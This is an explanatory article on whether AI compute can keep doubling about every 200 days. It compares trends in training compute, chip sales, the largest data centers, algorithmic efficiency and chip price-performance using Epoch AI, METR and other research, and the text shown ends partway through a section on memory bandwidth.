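# Can AI compute performance keep doubling about every 200 days?

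## What a 200-day doubling means

AI compute means both the calculation used to build and run artificial intelligence systems and the computing capacity that performs it. Companies have increased it exponentially since the early 2010s, mainly because models built with more compute have tended to perform better. Several measures of AI progress have doubled roughly every 200 days, including the capacity of the largest AI data center and the length of the software tasks that AI agents (systems that take many steps with little supervision) can finish. Whether such a pace can last for many years depends on chips, money, electricity, data and algorithms. It also depends on the quantity being measured, because "AI compute performance" can mean at least four things that grow at different speeds.

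### The arithmetic

A quantity that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year. With T = 200, it doubles 1.825 times a year, and 2^1.825 is about 3.5. At that pace, growth compounds to a factor of about 12.5 in two years, 560 in five and 310,000 in ten.

If performance grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles every 365 × ln 2 / ln g days. It doubles every 157 days if the yearly factor is 5, and every 276 days if the factor is 2.5.

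The usual comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 1.4 times a year, or a factor of 32 over ten years, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes in comparing hardware with algorithms. A factor of 32 is five doublings, which take 1,000 days at the 200-day pace.

Long projections are very sensitive to the doubling time. If it lengthens from 200 days to 250, the ten-year gain falls from 310,000 times to about 25,000.

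### Compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute in its glossary as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and use AI. People who measure its growth normally use the word more narrowly, for the number of calculations done or the number that a set of chips could do.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7. Theّ number of FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip does it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI's inputs and results, lists the training run for xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. At full speed, one H100 would take about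 8,000 years to do that run, and 100,000 of them would take about a month. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Data centers hold many kinds of chips, so analysts convert their counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for instance, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

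The conversion is based on chip specifications, but chips with the same peak speed can differ in practice, for example in how well they suit a particular job. The difference can be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Training and inference

Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, by adjusting them over a large body of data. For language models the data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use the standard approximation

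C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the data multiplies the bill by four.

Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but hundreds of millions of users ask for answers every week. Developers have found that a model often does better on hard problems if it can use more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. Training and inference can use much the same chips, so a developer has to divide its capacity between training new models, running finished ones, and doing many smaller research experiments.

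### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of improvement that make AI cheaper and are sometimes confused. Better chips raise price-performance, which is the computing speed or FLOP per dollar, while better training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance per FLOP. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute.

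Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new training run uses ten times the FLOP of an older one, and its algorithms need a quarter as much compute as the older ones to reach any given result. Its effective compute is then 40 times that of the older run.

Growth factors multiply in this way, so doubling times combine through their reciprocals:

1/T(effective) = 1/T(physical) + 1/T(algorithms)

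Ho and colleagues estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate still held, and physical training compute doubled every 157 days, effective compute would double about every 95 days. Across the 95% interval, that doubling time ranges from about 77 to 115 days. A single rate may also not describe the efficiency gains well, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that they were far smaller for small training runs than for large ones.

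### Four meanings of the question

Someone who asks whether AI compute performance can keep doubling every 200 days may be asking about any of these:

- The compute in one training run, counted in FLOP for the largest models.
- The world's computing capacity, counted in H100-equivalents across all AI chips in use. The chips sold each quarter and the size of the largest single data center are related measures.
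- Effective compute, which credits better algorithms as well as more chips.
- What models can do. The best-known measure with a doubling time is the time horizon of METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI agent is likely to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

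The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, not how many hours an agent can run. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Current trends differ a good deal. The figures below for training compute and new chip capacity come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The trend for the largest data center is also from Epoch AI. The time-horizon figure is the long-run trend since 2019 in METR (2026), which also reports faster growth since 2023. The last column shows what each rate would compound to over a decade and is not a forecast.

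| Quantity | Doubling time in days | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 157 | 5× | 10 million× |
| Time horizon, long-run trend | 196 | 3.6× | 400,000× |
| *The 200-day pace* | *200* | *3.5×* | *310,000×* |
| Largest AI data center | 212 | 3.3× | 150,000× |
| New chip capacity sold per quarter | 276 | 2.5× | 9,500× |
| *Moore's law* | *about 730* | *1.4×* | *32×* |

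How fast physical compute must grow depends on whether the 200-day doubling refers to physical or effective compute. If algorithms really halved the compute requirement every eight months, effective compute could double every 200 days while physical compute doubled only about once in three years. That is growth of about 25% a year, slower than Moore's law. For physical training compute itself to double every 200 days, it would have to grow 250% a year.

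The quantities behind these meanings are also linked, so a slowdown in one may slow the others. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress, for instance because researchers need chips for experiments. From this assumption and the steady growth of both compute and time horizon from 2019 to 2025, they derive that time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. They say their experimental support is limited. If they are right, better algorithms would not make up for a slowdown in chips.

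### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is all the capacity installed at a given moment, and the flow is the capacity added in a quarter or a year. For the stock to double every 200 days, each 200-day period has to add as much capacity as was installed at the start of that period. Starting from 100 units, the additions are 100, 200, 400 and then 800, so the flow also doubles every 200 days.

If factory output stays constant, the stock grows by a smaller percentage each period. Adding 100 units per period takes a stock of 100 to 200, 300, 400 and 500, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 50%, 33% and 25%. For the stock to keep growing exponentially, factory output must keep growing exponentially too, however large it already is.

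Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. Those figures imply that roughly 13 million were added in 2025. To keep doubling every 200 days, the stock would have to reach about 71 million by the end of 2026 and 250 million by the end of 2027. That would mean adding about 51 million in 2026 and 180 million in 2027.

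Suppose instead that the flow keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year. The stock then grows about 2.7 times in the first year and 2.6 times in the second, and its growth settles toward 2.5 times a year. A stock can outgrow its flow for a while, but not for long. It did so in 2025, when new installations rose 2.7 times by Epoch's estimate. The 276-day doubling time for new chips is therefore a better guide to where the world's capacity is heading than the stock's growth in any one year.

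These calculations don't account for old chips wearing out or becoming uneconomic. This matters little during fast growth, because when a stock triples every year, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of it. If growth slowed, replacements would take up a larger share of each year's output.

### What has to grow for a training run to grow

The compute in a training run is the peak speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips, the length of the run, and utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually deliver. Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest models since 2018 and found that each year chip speed grew by a factor of about 1.4, the number of chips by 1.7, and the length of runs by 1.5. Utilization grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, though only 22 models had usable figures for it.

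Speed and number of chips can be traced back to money. Together they equal the share of the world's capacity that the run receives, multiplied by that capacity. Capacity, once stock and flow grow at the same rate, grows as fast as spending on chips times price-performance, which Epoch AI measures as the combined computing performance of the chips sold in a quarter divided by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. This gives an identity in yearly growth factors:

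growth in training compute = spending × price-performance × share of capacity given to the run × length of run × utilization

An identity is true by definition and can't predict growth, but anyone who uses it to make a forecast must state where the growth will come from. If spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, price-performance by 1.5, share by 1.2, length by 1.1 and utilization by 1.05, the product is about 3.5, which matches a 200-day doubling. The factors for spending and price-performance are close to recent experience, and the other three are illustrative. If share, length and utilization stop rising, the product drops to 2.55 and the doubling time lengthens to 270 days.

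Those three terms must eventually stop growing. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and neither can the share of capacity, which depends on how much of the world's compute a developer controls and how much of that it devotes to one run. Epoch's article on frontier labs notes that if Anthropic and OpenAI together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years.

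The length of a training run has an economic limit, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Beyond some point, starting later is better than training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that point at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029.

A term with a ceiling can sustain the 200-day pace for only a limited time. Raising a run's share of world capacity from 10% to 100%, which is impossible in practice, would provide 3.3 doublings, or 664 days of growth. Lengthening the run from three months to nine would add 317 days, and doubling utilization would add another 200. Even this extreme case covers little more than three years. After that, spending and price-performance would have to supply the whole factor of 3.5 every year. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending would need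 to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

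## How fast AI compute has grown so far

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. That is roughly the pace of Moore's law. Since then it has doubled about every five or six months. Estimates for this later period have changed several times, partly because researchers collected more data and partly because compute growth in the largest training runs slowed.

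### The 3.4-month doubling of 2012 to 2018

*AI and Compute*, an influential early article that OpenAI published in 2018, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11-fold growth a year. Its data start with AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and end with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

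OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described its model in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples, including repeats. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods give 4.7 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3. An error of that size would hardly change the result, because a factor of 3 is only about one and a half doublings, while the 300,000-fold rise is about 18.

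The choice of systems matters more, since there were only 15. According to the chart's original caption, which the forecasting research group AI Impacts reproduces, they were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. A series of this kind follows the most expensive projects, and one unusual project near the end can change the slope of the trend line.

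Growth also started from a very low level. Between 2012 and 2014, most results used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100. After that, new methods let many more chips work on one problem in parallel. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to this use of more chips and to developers' willingness to pay for them, and less of it to faster chips.

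This pace did not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used more than 10^31 FLOP. That is tens of thousands of times the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

### Why later estimates were slower

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to contain a learning component, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example through more than 1,000 citations. For the 98 systems since 2010, they found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months, or about 170 days, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

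When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their larger dataset to the years OpenAI had analyzed, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. The interval was wide, 2.8 to 6.2 months, because five years of data give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Much of the difference comes from a few of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which from late 2015 used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems of their time. A trend line that ends in 2017 is steep because these systems are at its upper end. One that starts in 2017 is almost flat because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, one of the Go systems. This is why the researcher Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that the doubling time had risen to more than two years.

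Sevilla and colleagues prefer to describe the data as two separate trends. They think compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while a new group of very large company projects appeared around 2015, with compute doubling about every ten months. They chose the members of the second group by eye and set a numerical threshold afterwards, and they are not confident in the division. The second trend is fitted to only 16 systems, and the interval for its doubling time is 7.7 to 17.1 months. They suggest its slower growth may be due to the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of running thousands of chips together, budget limits, or large models that companies had kept secret.

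Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It looked at models that were among the ten largest when they came out, a definition less affected by a single extreme system. It found strong evidence of a real slowdown. In all 1,000 random resamples of the data, a trend with a break fitted better than constant exponential growth. The break falls around 2018.

The estimate of growth since the break still depends on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from 2017. Compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year without them, doubling every 176 days, and by a factor of 3.3 with them, doubling every 212 days, so including them moves the more recent trend from faster than the 200-day pace to slower. There is a good argument for leaving them out, since they differed from other large models in using most of their compute to simulate games for training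 data. Epoch AI prefers the figure without them.

The cause of the slowdown is uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware developers could already buy, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Training runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters (groups of linked chips), which take longer to build.

Language models' compute grew about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. That average includes faster growth until about mid-2020, while language models, too, were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. After that, the compute of the ten largest language models grew about 5-fold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3).

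### Training compute since 2020

Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The corresponding doubling times are 141 to 182 days, all faster than the 200-day pace. Over the period, the trend among the five largest models rose by a factor of about 10,000.

The table compares the main estimates. Ranges are 95% intervals for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% intervals for Epoch AI.

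| Estimate | Systems and period | Growth per year | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 large systems, 2012–2018 | 11× | 104 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 170 (152–189) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 179 (166–193) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, since 2018, without the two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 176 (159–198) |
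| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, since 2018, with them | 3.3× | 212 (179–246) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 157 (141–182) |

Individual record models fit these rates fairly well. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4 to 5 times a year from that level would give 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10^25. For December 2023, the calculation gives 4 to 8 × 10^25, and Google's Gemini Ultra, from that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI made the calculation after these models came out, so it was not a true forecast. With only the data from before GPT-3, the plausible rates would have ranged from 3 to 7 times a year. Growth from GPT-3 to the later Grok 4 also fits, at about 4.3 times a year.

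The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. The leading closed developers have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, so outsiders have to estimate the compute indirectly or leave a model out. Around spring 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the record should have roughly tripled by then. Either growth had paused, or someone had done a larger run without enough public information for outsiders to estimate its compute.

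### New chip capacity

Chip sales are easier to follow than training runs because most of the sellers are listed companies that publish accounts. Epoch AI uses revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips of each type are sold each quarter. In January 2026 it fitted a constant growth rate to the quarterly totals since 2022 and estimated that they grew by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 212 days.

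In October 2026 Epoch AI revised the figure to 2.5 times a year since 2024. The figure changed mainly because the earlier fit started in 2022, so it averaged a surge in 2023 with the slower growth that followed. Companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 that year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The quarterly estimates behind the January study show new capacity growing roughly sixfold, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. H100 sales alone rose from 32,000 to 422,000.

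Gaps in the early data may also have raised the January figure. Estimates for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, and these companies make up about a quarter of the total in the first quarter of that year. Adding them to the data looks like growth in the total, although Epoch AI expects the effect on the growth rate to be minimal. The data also track sales rather than working machines, so the totals are somewhat higher than the capacity developers can use.

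A longer series suggests that the recent growth rate is not unusually low and that growth in 2023 was unusually fast. Epoch AI found earlier that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. That earlier series measures a stock and the newer one a flow, but the two should grow at similar rates over several years.

It is hard to tell whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. New chips can change the totals abruptly. The total computing power of chips shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The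 number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

### The largest data center

Epoch AI's June 2026 study of the largest single data center provides the hardware series closest to the 200-day pace. Epoch's analysts worked out each site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculated how much computing that power could support with the chips the owner typically uses. A few owners, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had disclosed the type and number of their chips.

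The table gives the main records and the projections as they stood in June.

| Date | Site and owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 |
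| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight, Google | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | Cedar Rapids, QTS | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion, Meta | 3.7 million |

The analysts fitted a straight line to the logarithm of capacity for ten past records. The line's slope corresponds to growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling about every seven months.

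Ten records over less than two years, several of them expansions of the same site, are a weak basis for estimating a growth rate. The records themselves are also uncertain. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects that in 80% of cases the true capacity lies within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate and the true date within three months. To test how this uncertainty affects the growth rate, Epoch AI randomly altered the data 1,000 times, each time picking out the record-holders again and refitting the line. The middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or from 304 down to 155 days per doubling. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. The data are therefore compatible with doubling every 200 days, but also with much slower growth.

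The study covers only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but the analysts looked for the largest sites first, so the missing capacity matters less. They may still have missed a large site outside the United States.

The records are expected to follow the line unevenly. Epoch AI projected that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would return to the trend around the start of 2028. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the fitted line's value of about 1.3 million. The line reaches roughly 5 million by January 2028, well above the 3.7 million expected for Hyperion, so the return to trend would be only approximate. The projected record grows by about 2.2 times a year from Colossus 2 in July 2026 to Hyperion, and construction delays would lower that rate.

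The AI computing site with the highest performance does not necessarily host the largest training run, because its owner may divide the chips among many uses and a developer can link several sites for one run.

### AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found slower growth over a longer period. They collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

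AI compute performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% interval: 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power demand by a factor of 2.0, so both doubled about once a year. Performance grew faster than power demand because computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely through better chips. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so each contributed half of the growth in performance.

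Some of the gap between this rate and the 3.3 times a year for data centers comes from differences in what was measured. Pilz and colleagues measured speed with 16-bit numbers and included government and university machines, whose speed grew only 1.9 times a year. The leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year. Using each company system's best speed at any common precision raises that rate to 3.0 times a year, or a doubling every 230 days. The rest of the gap may come from the different years covered, since the data-center series begins in the middle of the investment boom.

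Comparing only the leading systems gives a lower growth rate than the trend across the top ten. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had more than 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. That is growth of less than 2 times a year. The rate is low because Summit was far ahead of most other systems of its time, so the top-ten trend is a better guide to what builders were generally doing.

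The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training run. Developers could therefore make their runs larger without first building a larger system, although they would have to take chips away from inference and experiments.

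### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Training compute has grown faster than the performance of the machines because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips, about a third to longer runs and a little over a quarter to faster chips. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the three factors multiply.

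The 80% ranges for yearly growth are 1.50 to 1.91 times for the number of chips, 1.37 to 1.71 times for the length of training runs, and 1.36 to 1.48 times for chip speed. Developers do not publish all three numbers for every model, so each estimate uses a somewhat different set of models. As a check, the analysts multiplied the three numbers for the models that had all of them. The product grew 4.3 times a year, close to the 4.2 times they found for training compute directly.

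Until recently, more and faster chips increased the computing power behind the largest training runs about 2.4-fold a year, almost the same as the growth in installed Nvidia computing power since 2019. Longer runs accounted for most of the remaining growth in training compute.

### Why very long runs do not pay

The nine-month limit on run length follows from a simple model of the gain from starting later. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed release date, and must use the hardware and methods that exist when the run begins. If these improve together at a continuous rate g, a run of length L delivers effective compute in proportion to

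L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the benefit of training for longer, and the second is the progress the developer gives up by starting earlier. Their product is largest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip price-performance 1.35-fold. Together they improve by a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4 per year. The best length for a training run is 1/g, which is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. The best length would be about 12 months if algorithms improved only twofold a year, and less than 6 months if they improved sixfold.

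The limit on run length is gradual. A 4.3-month run delivers 82% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day, with half the FLOP. A 17-month run would deliver about a quarter less effective compute than the best possible.

The model leaves out growth in budgets, which would be another reason to wait. Epoch AI justifies this by arguing that developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. The model also treats progress as smooth, although new chips arrive in generations.

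Run lengths have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, slightly slower than in the longer series above. If that continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that chip price-performance has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Using this figure in the formula lowers the limit from 8.6 months to 8.0, so run lengths would reach it only a couple of months sooner.

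How much growth remains after excluding the effect of longer training runs depends on which estimates one combines. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, the remaining growth is a factor of 3.6, and the doubling time rises from 157 days to about 200. With the figures since 2018, 4.2 for compute and 1.53 for run length, the remaining factor is 2.7 and the doubling time is about 250 days.

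Developers can make up the loss by adding chips faster, and the chips don't all have to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each trained across several clusters. But even growth of 3.6 times a year is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity, so the largest runs could sustain it only by taking a rising share of the world's chips.

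## What chip measurements and physical limits allow

Better chips let compute grow without a larger budget. Some improvements can continue as long as manufacturers keep refining their processes, but others can happen only once or a few times. Physics also limits how little energy a calculation can use and how quickly chips can exchange data.

### How chips get faster

Most of the computation in an AI model is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies rows of numbers by columns and adds up the products. The oldest way to do more of it is to use more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. Nvidia's P100 chip, from 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors, and its B200, from 2024, has 208 billion. Part of the increase came from smaller transistors and part from more silicon, since the B200 joins two large pieces of it in one package.

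Designers can also specialize the circuits. A general-purpose processor uses much of its area and energy to handle instructions, while a matrix unit does a block of multiplications and additions at once. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the speed of general-purpose processors on a single task grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018. Google's first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency.

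The industry cannot repeat that jump, because new AI chips now replace other AI chips, but smaller gains of the same kind continue. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia added matrix units in 2017, then hardware for moving blocks of data, and later a dedicated memory for partial sums. Each addition relieved a bottleneck that the previous one had exposed.

Faster memory and links do not raise a chip's peak speed, but they let it reach more of that speed. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists memory read speeds of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 8 terabytes a second for the B200. The links between chips are much slower. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's links at 450 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its eight-chip server and 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second to chips in other servers.

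### From 32-bit to 4-bit numbers

Developers used to train neural networks mainly with 32-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so developers moved to 16 bits, then 8, and now 4 for some work. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. The H100, for example, does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones.

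A 4-bit number has only 16 possible patterns. In the usual format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Groups of 16 or 32 numbers share a scaling factor to cover a wider range, which raises storage to between 4.25 and 4.5 bits per number. Developers still keep the most sensitive calculations in wider formats, especially in training.

In Epoch AI's hardware data, the P100 did 11 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, and the B200 does 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, about 820 times as many. The table divides that gain into three parts, but only roughly, because extra transistors do not always add speed in proportion.

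| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2024 | Factor | Doublings | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More transistors | 14× | 3.8 | Yes, while transistors shrink or packages grow |
| Narrower numbers, 32 to 4 bits | 8× | 3.0 | Two more halvings at most |
| Matrix units and other design changes | 7.5× | 2.9 | Only in part |

These 9.7 doublings took almost eight years, or about 300 days each. Even the counting method that shows the fastest growth, which includes the full gain from every change of number format, falls short of the 200-day pace. In plain 32-bit arithmetic, the B200 is less than six times as fast as the P100 and slightly slower than the H100.

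Going from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1 would provide two more doublings, enough to sustain the 200-day pace for 400 days. No format can be narrower than one bit, and models may lose too much accuracy before reaching that limit. Designers can still shift silicon from wide formats to narrow ones. Nvidia's GB300 does 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the earlier GB200, but its 16-bit speed is about the same.

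### Measured rates

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It measures performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the bit width of the numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Doubling a chip's speed just by halving the width therefore does not improve its measured performance.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, to its Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

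Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are a weak basis for estimating a long-term rate, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 47% a year.

Chip sellers' profit margins also affect this measure. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. If every buyer could get the TPU's ratio, average price-performance would rise about 2.6-fold. This one-time gain would equal 270 days of growth at the 200-day pace.

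Peak speed per chip has grown more slowly than price-performance in one long series and faster in another. Epoch AI finds that speed with 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year across many manufacturers' chips, doubling every 2.3 years, not counting the additional gain from matrix units. According to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson studied only Nvidia's data-center chips and found a doubling time of 1.43 years.

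The arrival of matrix units probably explains much of the difference. 16-bit speed doubled about every 1.4 years from the P100, which had no matrix units, to the Blackwell Ultra of 2025. Measured from the V100 of 2017, the first Nvidia chip with matrix units, it doubled about every 1.9 years. The slower rate is the better guide to the future because the gain from introducing matrix units was a one-time gain.

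The next table compares these rates with the 200-day pace. The last column shows 200 days divided by each doubling time, which is each rate's share of that pace on a logarithmic scale. The energy-efficiency figure comes from the supercomputer study by Pilz and colleagues.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time in days | Share of the 200-day pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers | 1.34× | 860 | 23% |
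| 16-bit peak speed, many manufacturers | 1.36× | 820 | 24% |
| Price-performance since 2023 | 1.49× (1.36–1.66) | 630 (500–820) | 32% (24–40%) |
| 16-bit peak speed, Nvidia data-center chips | 1.62× | 520 | 38% |

Price-performance is the most relevant row for a buyer with a fixed budget. It supplies about a third of the pace.

### Why peak speed can mislead

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its memory delivers numbers quickly enough. An H100 can do about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To produce a token of text, a model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. With 8-bit parameters and a single user, the chip would therefore run at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

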